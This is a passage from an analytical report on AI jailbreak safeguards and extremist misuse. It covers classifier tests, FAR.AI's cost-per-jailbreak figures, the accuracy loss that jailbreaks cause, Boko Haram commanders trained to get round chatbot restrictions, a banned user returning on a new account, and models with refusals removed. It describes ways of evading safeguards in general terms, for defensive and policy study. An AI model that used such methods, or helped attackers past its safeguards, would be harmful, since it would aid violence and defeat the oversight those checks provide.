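The final design clearly saves a lot of computing, but its gain in security is less certain because the testers found so few weaknesses. If it were no better than the design before it, they would still have found one weakness or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. It also refused slightly more ordinary requests than the two designs before it. Anthropic compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 2025 design refused only 0.073% when the researchers set it up again for this study, so most of that improvement did not come from the final design.

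A universal jailbreak may exist even for a design with a zero in the last column. Experts outside the paid programme found some for the third design, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The final design withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, though testers found one serious weakness, which took them 30 hours. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic published these results, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

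Getting past a classifier can also make a model's answers worse, much as the emoji code made Islamic State posts less persuasive. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks on the old design. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, normally scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Defenders can't count on losses that large, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept almost all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding under FAR.AI's jailbreaks, and newer research suggests that the loss disappears as models become more capable.

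### Covering whole subjects

The early classifiers covered only a narrow set of questions about weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it extended them to most requests about biology and chemistry and to a broad range of cybersecurity work. Anthropic feared that the model could give real help to well-funded attackers, and many questions in these subjects are useful to both attackers and legitimate researchers. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any request that the classifiers flag, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch.

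This happened in just under 5% of sessions at first, while the 2025–26 system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had blocked one request in 2,000. A session can contain many requests, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the new safeguards clearly affected many more people. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

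Before the release, paid testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic wrote that "it is likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks", and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them at scale.

AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted access to the model soon after its release because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked that jailbreak "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers only the known attack, not variations of it.

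Anthropic has since reduced the number of requests it blocks. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but kept those on subjects such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers the new safeguards as strong as the old ones.

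That is possible if the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but not if Anthropic only raised the threshold for blocking. To find out which happened, testers have to measure both kinds of error on the same model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that does this by combining how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, including under attack, with how often it answers harmless ones.

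### Monitoring, bans and vetted users

Someone can split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and ask about each in a separate conversation. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time would miss the connection. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' data, so that its staff could look for attacks that run across many requests. Customers lose some privacy, although Anthropic says it logs every time a person looks at the data, doesn't use it to train models, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

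Monitoring also helps a developer decide which accounts to ban. AISI lists bans among the safeguards that companies may use, but its tests measure how hard a model is to jailbreak, not how soon the company would notice the tester. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a task and could go back and start again whenever the classifiers blocked it. Developers learn more about a classifier when the attacker can continue, but the results leave out any protection that bans would add.

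That protection could be substantial. Anthropic's testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final 2026 design and found one serious weakness. If the company banned each account after 100 attempts, an ordinary user repeating that search would need nearly 2,000 accounts. Attackers also can't practise privately against Anthropic's classifiers, whereas anyone can do so against the image hash that Facebook published.

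Bans and classifiers rely on what a user does, so vetting who the user is helps when a security engineer and a criminal would ask the same question. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model, both released on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a separate verification programme for each field.

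The cybersecurity programme has three levels of access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and applicants choose the one that suits their work. Fewer classifiers block requests from those who qualify, so Anthropic can keep stricter filters for everybody else without stopping security teams from doing their jobs. But the arrangement depends on reliable vetting, and a dishonest employee or someone who took over an approved account would face fewer barriers than an ordinary user. Checking how each organisation uses its access also becomes harder as more join.

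### How long experts need

AISI has worked with leading developers to attack their models' safeguards, and by December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Some systems had become much harder to break. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, by how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. The first model took 10 minutes to break, because a publicly known attack worked. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new attack.

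The 40-fold increase doesn't establish a general trend, because it compares only two models and covers biological misuse, one of the subjects that companies defend best. AISI found much less progress on other subjects and on some companies' models. Even among very recent releases, simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some systems, while others took experts many hours to break. Some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

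More capable models were not generally safer. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing them. A capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker classifier doesn't.

AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, partly because it keeps getting cheaper to build a model with any given ability. A dangerous ability that only a few well-defended models have today will probably spread to models with weaker protection. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay misuse and give governments and others time to prepare. How much time depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed as well on cybersecurity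 tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Some attacks still succeed against newer models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For help with chemical weapons, the estimate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who made 20 attempts would have about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 69% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. One success might yield only a single useful answer, though, because these are not universal jailbreaks.

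### The price of a jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI tried to compare safeguards by estimating how much money an attacker would need to break them. The researchers tested four leading models in July 2026. They collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, wrote software to combine them, and tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester.

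The researchers first tested each combination on a small number of harmful requests, then tested only those that did well on more. The full set had 360 requests, divided equally among five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in any one area. The researchers estimated the cost from the price of the queries in the random search and the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

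| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs differ by more than a hundredfold, so an attacker whom one model refuses may do better to switch to another. Expert knowledge also made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations, which weren't tailored to any particular model, were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones.

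The figure of over $14,000 is a statistical minimum, because the researchers found no universal jailbreak whose cost they could measure. Even if 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random search of 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of missing them all. The search also left out methods that adjust an attack in response to a model's answers. Timm and colleagues give AISI's automated technique from February as an example. The search therefore shows that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted a broad collection of fixed attacks, but it doesn't show whether they would resist an attacker who adapts.

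The low figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so $58 doesn't include the work of building it. They also depend on what a company charges for each query, so a more expensive model would look better defended even if its safeguards were identical. A different calculation in the same study gives other amounts but ranks the models in the same order.

The automated graders probably undercounted successes. The researchers checked 600 responses by hand and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. This makes the two weaker models look slightly safer than they are, but it can't explain a difference as large as 385 to zero.

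FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result. It describes $58 as enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area the researchers tested, but the full study required success in only one area for that figure. Neither the expert's choices nor the random search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, whereas its predecessor, Grok 4.3, had ten. In the other four areas, the two searches found at least as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. AISI had also found that biology was better defended than other subjects across the industry.

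Timm and colleagues think the weaker models could catch up, because other companies already use publicly described defences against every type of attack that worked. They attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on several layers of classifiers. The test also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Testers and real attackers

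Expert testers have advantages that a criminal lacks. Companies invite and often pay them, so they can fail thousands of times without risking a ban or a police investigation. Seven hours of expert work might take a real attacker weeks if they had to replace accounts and hide their identity. AISI also expects a beginner to need far longer than its experts did to develop a similar attack.

But most beginners don't have to develop a jailbreak if somebody else has published one that still works. The public attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 15 minutes to use. How long a safeguard delays a beginner therefore depends partly on how quickly the developer finds and blocks jailbreaks already in circulation.

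Testers also have a clearer goal than attackers, because they work from a fixed list of questions and their graders can compare each answer with what an unprotected model would write. After a successful jailbreak, an attacker who wants to make a weapon still has to work out whether the answer is right and then act on it. FAR.AI scored answers for detail and relevance but didn't check their accuracy. AISI cautions that its measure of how often a model complies doesn't capture whether a beginner could use the information.

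In other ways, the tests make safeguards look stronger than they are. A popular model has far more users than any test has testers, and those users have months to try to get past its safeguards. If 10,000 people each spent one hour attacking Fable 5, that would be ten times the 1,000 hours that Anthropic reported before its release. Some attackers would also have more to gain than a tester's reward, since Anthropic expects criminals who could profit from cyberattacks to try to get past its safeguards.

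Testers normally report what they find, and the developer can then fix it. Criminals have strong reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, so a developer may learn of it only by noticing how they use the model.

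## What have extremists done with AI models so far?

A would-be attacker needs a jailbreak only if the model refuses a plain request. In July, Tech Against Terrorism (2026) launched a benchmark that measures how often models refuse requests for help with terrorism. For the pilot, researchers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. They used no jailbreaks and did not try again after a refusal. Some requests stated a harmful purpose, some gave no purpose, and some claimed to come from a researcher.

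| Outcome | Share of the relevant answers |
|---|---|
| Model refused outright | 57% |
| Model warned of the danger, then answered anyway | 15% |
| Model helped when the request stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Model helped when the same request claimed a research purpose | 42% |
| Model refused a request about explosives | about 80% |
| Model helped with avoiding detection, planning by AI agents or autonomous operations | about two-thirds |

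About a third of all answers helped with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. An answer counted as help only if it went beyond what equivalent web searches found, which partly addresses the objection that all this information is already online.

The models' safeguards worked better on explosives, an obvious danger, than on less obvious subjects such as avoiding detection. The models also relied heavily on users' stated purposes, which they couldn't verify. But a genuine researcher would give the same reason as a liar. The pilot included only harmful requests, so it can't show how many legitimate users would lose help if models became stricter.

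The pilot's average refusal rate of 57% doesn't reflect what most people would encounter. Someone had removed the refusals from two of the 27 models, which helped with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, the other 25 refused about 61%. The average also counts an obscure open-weight model as much as a service with hundreds of millions of users, and Anthropic's Claude was among the safest models in the pilot. But real users can rephrase a question after a refusal, so the pilot probably understates how much help a persistent person could get.

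Other tests also found that elaborate jailbreaks are often unnecessary. A 2024 West Point study put 2,250 requests about terrorism to five AI services. Direct requests succeeded almost as often as jailbreaks, according to *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026). In 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots by posing as teenagers planning violence. Eight helped, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*. Claude, the only one that reliably discouraged the plans, refused in just 68% of its responses.

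### A gap between the official categories

The benchmark's designers complain that governments don't measure any of this systematically. The US government's testing agreements with leading developers cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and an executive order of June 2026 set up further tests of cyber abilities. These tests cover terrorism only where it overlaps with one of those subjects.

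*Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) found much the same in Europe and in the companies' own rules. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers does not list terrorism as a separate risk, and Britain's AISI tests for criminal misuse without naming terrorism. The main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not treat it separately either, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists as possible users of weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI and Anthropic have included extremism in tests of recent models, but did not define the term when they published the results. Heath tests models for both companies as a consultant.

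In November 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would require yearly assessments of how terrorists use generative AI, as The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) reported. Heath points out that the bill would impose no duties on the companies that develop AI models.

The uneven refusals in the pilot suggest that general safeguards against violence don't cover terrorism well, so a separate category could be useful. But more testing for terrorism would take resources. Glazzard and colleagues argue that security agencies have limited money and attention, and that cyberattacks by hostile states and criminals may deserve more of both.

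### What former Boko Haram members describe

The most detailed account of an organised group using AI comes from Nigeria. Reports in July 2026 that the jihadist group Boko Haram had consulted ChatGPT are based on *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study by the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both of the group's rival factions, one of which is aligned with the Islamic State. Besides ChatGPT, they named Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

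The former members said their factions had asked AI to identify captured equipment, fix weapons, improve explosives and suggest tactics, and had used it after attacks to work out what went wrong. They said it had helped them make more powerful bombs and had advised them to send smaller, better coordinated units. Some of these questions were general enough for a model to answer for anyone. Models should have refused the others, and did refuse some. But one interviewee, quoted by ADF Magazine, described simply asking how to build a bomb, "and then it tells you how".

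Between 2023 and 2025, foreign jihadists visited one faction's camps to teach selected commanders how to use AI and get around its restrictions. One session reportedly drew 30 to 50 people. Both factions set up specialist units, which managed paid accounts on several services. Refusals did not stop the trained users, who could ask the outside trainers for help. When a company blocked an account, they moved to another.

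Lower-ranking fighters generally had no access to the AI tools and had to pass their questions up to commanders or the AI unit. Leaders wanted to keep control over the tools, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). A safeguard that most fighters can't evade may therefore still fail, because only a few people in the group need to know how to evade it.

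Juelich's interviews are good evidence that both factions used AI, but weaker evidence of how much it helped. She does not measure the improvement or argue that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The former members were speaking from memory and may credit AI with gains that had other causes. Juelich found that AI skills reached the group by the same routes as knowledge of weapons and tactics, so the group could have learned to make better bombs from human teachers.

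The sources also disagree on how current the accounts are. Small Wars Journal dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. Either way, the training sessions took place before Anthropic introduced the broad classifiers on Fable 5. The study did not test whether the group's methods would work against the newest safeguards.

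Before Juelich published, several researchers had played down terrorists' use of AI. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) described adoption as slow and largely experimental, and noted that organised criminals had taken up the technology faster. Glazzard and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that AI made some terrorist activities more efficient but had not transformed them. Juelich's interviews challenge Wells's view more than Glazzard's. Outside researchers could easily have missed how organised the use was, because public cases and online propaganda reveal little about a chatbot that commanders consult in a camp. But more efficient bomb-making and planning still fits Glazzard's conclusion, even if people die as a result.

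### Attackers without a group

Several of the best-known cases involve people who acted without an extremist organisation, and some had no clear political cause. In December 2021, British police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. He planned to kill Queen Elizabeth and had discussed the plan with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. A safeguard that only detects dangerous technical information would not help in a case like this, because the danger lies in how the chatbot responds to the plan.

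In May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed pupils at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. According to court records cited by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the attacker had used ChatGPT to research the attack. Wells says the attacker also used it to draft a manifesto. GNET says the deliberate choice of female victims reflects incel misogyny, but the attacker did not claim to be an incel. Planning a stabbing takes little specialist knowledge, so many questions that would help an attacker would look harmless on their own, and a system would have to detect the intention behind them.

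Wells discusses two more cases from 2025. In January, a person who died by suicide in an explosion in Las Vegas had used generative AI to help plan the explosion. In June, New York police arrested a person for throwing a home-made bomb onto subway tracks. The suspect claimed to have "used AI" to help make it. If that is true, the suspect made the kind of request that models should refuse, but we can't tell from a suspect's brief statement whether a safeguard failed or what the AI contributed.

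Wells judged that, in the public cases he examined, AI models had not given attackers any ability that was hard to get elsewhere. The terrorism benchmark paper argues that this is the wrong standard. A chatbot may never supply one decisive piece of information, but over a long conversation it can correct a mistake, settle a doubt and make the user feel that someone takes the plan seriously. This argument is plausible, particularly for someone like Chail, but it is hard to test because nobody can know whether the same person would have gone ahead without the chatbot.

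Recorded cases of extremists using AI in plots and attacks are rising. Broekaert and Webber's database, described in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (2025), contains cases in which plotters used AI to learn, visualize an attack and refine their tactics. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker listed more than 30 public cases in which AI had assisted a plot or attack. These cases were linked to more than 70 deaths, though AI did not necessarily cause them.

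Counts of extremist AI use also depend on how it is defined. United with Israel reports that MEMRI counts the New Orleans attacker, who killed 14 people on New Year's Day 2025, because he prepared with AI-enabled smart glasses. According to Broekaert and Clarke, he used the glasses for reconnaissance. An ordinary hidden camera could have served the same purpose, and no safeguard on a language model would have applied.

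Terrorism cases involving AI would increase as more people used chatbots, even if AI made no difference to terrorism. If the number of plots stayed the same while the share of plotters who used chatbots rose from 10% to 50%, plots involving AI would increase fivefold. Wells expects something like this as people replace ordinary web searches with chatbots. To find out whether AI makes attacks more frequent or more deadly, researchers would need to compare plotters who used it with similar plotters who did not.

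### A banned user who came back

The clearest public case of a banned user returning to an AI service ended in a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. No public report on the case links her to an extremist group.

CP24's *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account after ban* (2026) describes a letter in which OpenAI explained how it had handled the shooter's accounts. OpenAI's software detected the first account, and human reviewers examined it. The company closed the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The shooter then got past the systems meant to stop banned users from opening new accounts. OpenAI found her second account only after the police named her.

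The software caught the original misuse, but the ban did not stop the teenager from returning on a second account. Boko Haram's units had trainers and helpers abroad to keep them supplied with accounts, but this teenager apparently returned without any such organisation. OpenAI had the second account's conversations on its own systems but did not connect them with a person it had already judged dangerous enough to ban.

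Outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT helped the attacker plan, encouraged her or refused, because nobody has published what she asked or how the model replied. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the conversations on her first account described gun violence. OpenAI refused the British Columbia government's request for the chat records, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. The province's premier said in February that the police had them.

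The legal dispute is mostly about the decision not to call the police. In a lawsuit filed in California in September, British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders overruled them. No court has tested the allegation. Victims and their families have also sued, and OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss their claims (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*), arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia.

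OpenAI has since changed its rules and says it would have referred the first account to the police under the new ones. It also promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban. A lower threshold for referrals would catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but police would also receive more reports about users who were writing fiction or venting their anger.

The case also shows that AI companies can report only the misuse they detect. OpenAI would probably not have found this account without the attack. After Juelich's study appeared, OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with the police. Anthropic mentioned its automated safeguards and the teams that investigate threats. In these statements, neither company said how many terrorist accounts it had found or whether they included the ones Juelich's interviewees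 described.

Intelligence agencies and independent researchers have other evidence of how extremists use AI models. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a centre where officials and company representatives could pool what they know without exposing secrets. A shared list of banned users might make it harder for a group like Boko Haram to move from one service to another, but it would also spread the effects of a wrongful ban to other services.

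### What supporters tell each other

Islamic State supporters recommend AI to one another, but also warn that it may expose them. *AI-powered Translation* (Bolpagni, 2025) describes a 2023 guide in which a pro-Islamic State media outlet explained how to use AI tools while protecting one's privacy. In April 2025, another outlet used the Rocket.Chat server to share a guide to the tools and their security risks.

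The group's Afghan branch gives similar advice in its English-language magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*. Small Wars Journal's *ISIS-K and AI* (2026) reports that the branch encourages supporters to use chatbots for research and propaganda but tells them not to share information that could identify them. In an earlier issue, the branch called knowledge of AI a religious duty for every Muslim, according to Harici's *ISIL orders supporters to master AI as a religious obligation*.

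Glazzard and colleagues point out that a terrorist's use of AI may give the authorities advance warning or evidence, and they think fear of surveillance may be one reason uptake has been limited. Keeping records of AI use may therefore deter some people whom a classifier would miss. It did not deter Boko Haram's factions, which controlled who could use the tools and switched accounts when one became risky. It also does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

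Supporters can benefit from AI without risking a refusal or leaving a record at an AI company. On 6 May 2025, a user of the Rocket.Chat server posted a video of an al-Naba editorial being read aloud in Arabic, with English subtitles. According to the accompanying comment, the video's maker had used Whisper, a free speech-recognition model from OpenAI, to transcribe and translate the audio. Another supporter praised the translation that day and welcomed the use of AI to spread the group's material. The chat room had more than 10,800 users.

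Whisper transcribes any speech it receives, so the maker didn't have to get around refusals. Anyone can also download it and run it on their own computer, where OpenAI can't see the audio or close an account. The maker may have chosen Whisper to avoid being logged, or because it is free and works well. Bolpagni does not report the reason, or whether the maker ran it locally.

AI helped modestly, since a bilingual supporter could have written the same subtitles, though more slowly. Translating a video into English can help it reach more potential recruits, but it can also make the video easier for moderators to catch. Bolpagni found that platforms were more likely to remove the group's English material than its Arabic material.

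### Models without refusals

The benchmark's designers worry most about open-weight language models that someone has modified to stop refusing requests. These modified models are publicly available, and the two in the pilot answered nearly everything they were asked. A person who runs one privately needs no account, and the developer can't see the conversations.

Glazzard and colleagues doubt that AI will transform terrorism, partly because terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. The benchmark's designers accept that terrorists have this preference, but reply that a downloaded model without refusals is almost exactly that kind of tool.

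It fits less well for the most capable models. The largest ones need far more computing power than one person has at home, and removing refusals can make a model's answers worse. Someone could rent out access to a large model without refusals, but the service might keep records and the authorities could act against it. Extremists also have less reason to seek such a model while popular chatbots answer many of their questions. Boko Haram's factions apparently used DeepSeek and Meta AI through ordinary online accounts, even though both companies have released models that anyone can download.

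The designers do not want to ban open-weight models. They want developers to try removing a model's refusals before release and publish the results, and companies that run models for paying customers to check who uses versions without refusals. Neither measure would reveal what someone does with a copy already on their own computer. Police would probably learn of that only by examining the computer, or from a suspect who volunteers it, as the one in New York did.

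## What does the moderation record predict for AI safeguards, and where does the comparison fail?

Social media platforms and AI companies deal with some of the same people, using some of the same kinds of software. But an Islamic State supporter who posts a video wants something different from a person who asks a chatbot how to build a bomb. The table compares a platform with an AI model that a company runs on its own servers.

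| | Moderated platform | Safeguarded AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Many people see a recognisable post | The user gets enough correct, usable help |
| Need for an audience | Essential, so people must be able to understand a disguised post | None, so only the model has to understand a disguised request |
| Cost of one failure | Usually some extra views before the platform removes the post | Anything from nothing to a mass-casualty attack |
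| Who can check the result | The poster, who can see whether the post is up and how many people watched it | The user can see that the model answered, but may not know whether it is right |
| What the provider sees | Posts, and how they spread between accounts | Every request and answer, but few links between users |
| Substitutes | Other services, usually with a smaller audience | Other models, including downloaded ones, as well as websites, books and human teachers |

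### Success without an audience

Propagandists need an audience, which helps moderators because they can join it. Any reader of a coded post can learn the code and pass it on. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot alone has no readers who might reveal the method, and the request can look like gibberish to other people as long as the model can decode it.

A jailbreak posted on social media can help thousands of beginners, but the developer can read the post too, just as a platform can learn a shared code. As with the boogaloo movement's code names, exposure matters only if the company acts on it. DeepSeek apparently did not, since a jailbreak published for one of its models worked unchanged on the next.

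A single failure can also matter more for an AI safeguard than for a moderation system. A platform that blocks 99 of every 100 copies of a video prevents most of the harm, while someone who wants dangerous instructions may need only one answer. But some AI misuse, like propaganda, depends on repeated success. A group that uses a chatbot to translate its weekly newsletter needs regular help, and each refusal slows it down. Someone building a complicated weapon may also need many correct answers. Anthropic applied similar reasoning in a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in July 2026. A jailbreak gets a higher rating if it works on many kinds of task, partly because an attacker may need to complete several steps to cause harm.

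A platform that misses a harmful post can limit the damage by deleting it before more people see it. An AI company has to stop a harmful answer before the user reads it, though it can still ban the user or call the police if it discovers the mistake later.

### How good are the answers?

Someone who jailbreaks a model may be unable to tell how good its answer is. If the jailbreak also makes the answer worse, that gives some protection even after the safeguards have failed.

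Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much worse the answers get. Few people can grade a bomb recipe, so the researchers used questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them. They did this by instructing or training some models to refuse a whole subject. For another model, they reworded mathematics problems to mention bombs and similar things, which triggered its existing refusals. They then tried eight jailbreaks and calculated

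jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

counting only questions that the jailbroken model answered. A model that normally gets 90% of questions right, but only 45% when jailbroken, has a tax of 50%. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, even among jailbreaks that were about equally good at getting past refusals. How often a jailbreak gets an answer is therefore a poor guide to how useful the answers are.

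Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five models made by Anthropic, their employer. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. The researchers asked each multiple-choice science question in ten ways and counted the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length.

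Those averages include many jailbreaks that the classifiers would have stopped. When Zhu and colleagues tried the same methods on 25 harmful biology requests, most almost never got past Anthropic's latest classifier, and some of those that did get past it reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The exception was the automated technique that AISI announced in February 2026, which got past the classifier 92–100% of the time on the three protected models and reduced their accuracy by less than 5%. The researchers advise developers who argue that a model is safe not to assume that a jailbreak will make its answers much worse.

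Even a small loss can matter in a long task. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers, the model normally gets each one right 90% of the time, and the user can't spot mistakes.

| Accuracy lost to the jailbreak | Chance that one answer is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| 2% (AISI's technique on Opus 4.6) | 88% | 28% |
| 7.7% (average for Opus 4.6) | 83% | 16% |
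| 33.1% (average for Haiku 4.5) | 60% | 0.6% |

Jailbreaks may reduce performance on long tasks by more than the averages show. Zhu and colleagues found that performance fell more on questions that required reasoning than on those that mostly required recall. In a preliminary test, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average when it carried out a task as an agent, though the researchers tried only some of the jailbreaks. They tested only one company's models, and harmless questions may be an imperfect substitute for harmful ones.

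Much of the protection in the table comes from the model's ordinary mistakes, which become rarer as models improve. A model that got each answer right 99% of the time would get all ten right about 90% of the time. Users who know the subject can also spot an error and ask again, so unreliable answers hinder a lone beginner more than a group with its own bomb-maker. Anthropic's scale reflects this by rating a jailbreak lower if an expert has to pick out the useful answers.

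### What the company can see

Every request to a chatbot like Claude passes through the company's servers, so the company can see far more of an attacker's work than Facebook can see of a plot on an encrypted app. But it sees little of the social activity that helps platforms find extremists. A former member of Meta's generative AI safety team explains the difference in Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*. People could easily get around software that looked only at the content of posts, platforms found, so moderators came to rely more on behaviour. They looked at how fast a post spread and which accounts shared it, for example, but a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't spread.

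AI companies can still look for patterns across accounts, but they depend more than platforms do on judging the words themselves. Coded language and rewording defeat that part of moderation most easily. There are also no bystanders to report a dangerous conversation.

The biggest difference may be how much users lose by leaving. When Reddit banned r/Incels, the community's new website had only an eighth as many people posting as the subreddit did. Someone who leaves Claude for a less protected chatbot has no audience to lose and gives up only what Claude can do that the other chatbot can't. If the other chatbot is good enough, Claude's safeguard has achieved little.

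Anthropic's scale also illustrates how a safeguard can lose its value without becoming easier to break. Its example is Log4Shell, a dangerous flaw in widely used software that experts disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak would have rated as severe if it had let a model find the flaw when no other tool could. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that revealed it today would rate zero.

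### Six predictions

Despite these differences, the moderation record suggests six predictions about AI safeguards that future evidence could contradict.

If AI safeguards follow the same pattern as moderation, old jailbreaks will start working again when a company stops checking for them. Boogaloo groups went back to exposed code names once Facebook's enforcement lapsed, and in 2026 Islamic State supporters were still using tricks from 2020. The reused DeepSeek jailbreak is the nearest AI example, but it is weak evidence because DeepSeek may never have blocked the method. A better test would run a fixed collection of published jailbreaks on every new model. The prediction would be wrong if methods that a company had once blocked almost never worked again, even after it cut its safety staff. Such testing is feasible, since Gray Swan already tests new models as they come out and has published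 results on chemical weapons for 54 of them.

Attackers will probably also move to the least protected model that meets their needs, as Islamic State supporters moved to UpScrolled when it had little moderation. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. It draws on workshops held between March 2024 and January 2025 with 43 experts in trust and safety, the field that includes content moderation and other work to protect people online. One expert on hate and harassment said that abusers had experimented with chatbots and were "escalating to open source models" as the chatbots gained safeguards. This is one person's observation, and no published study has measured how many attackers switch.

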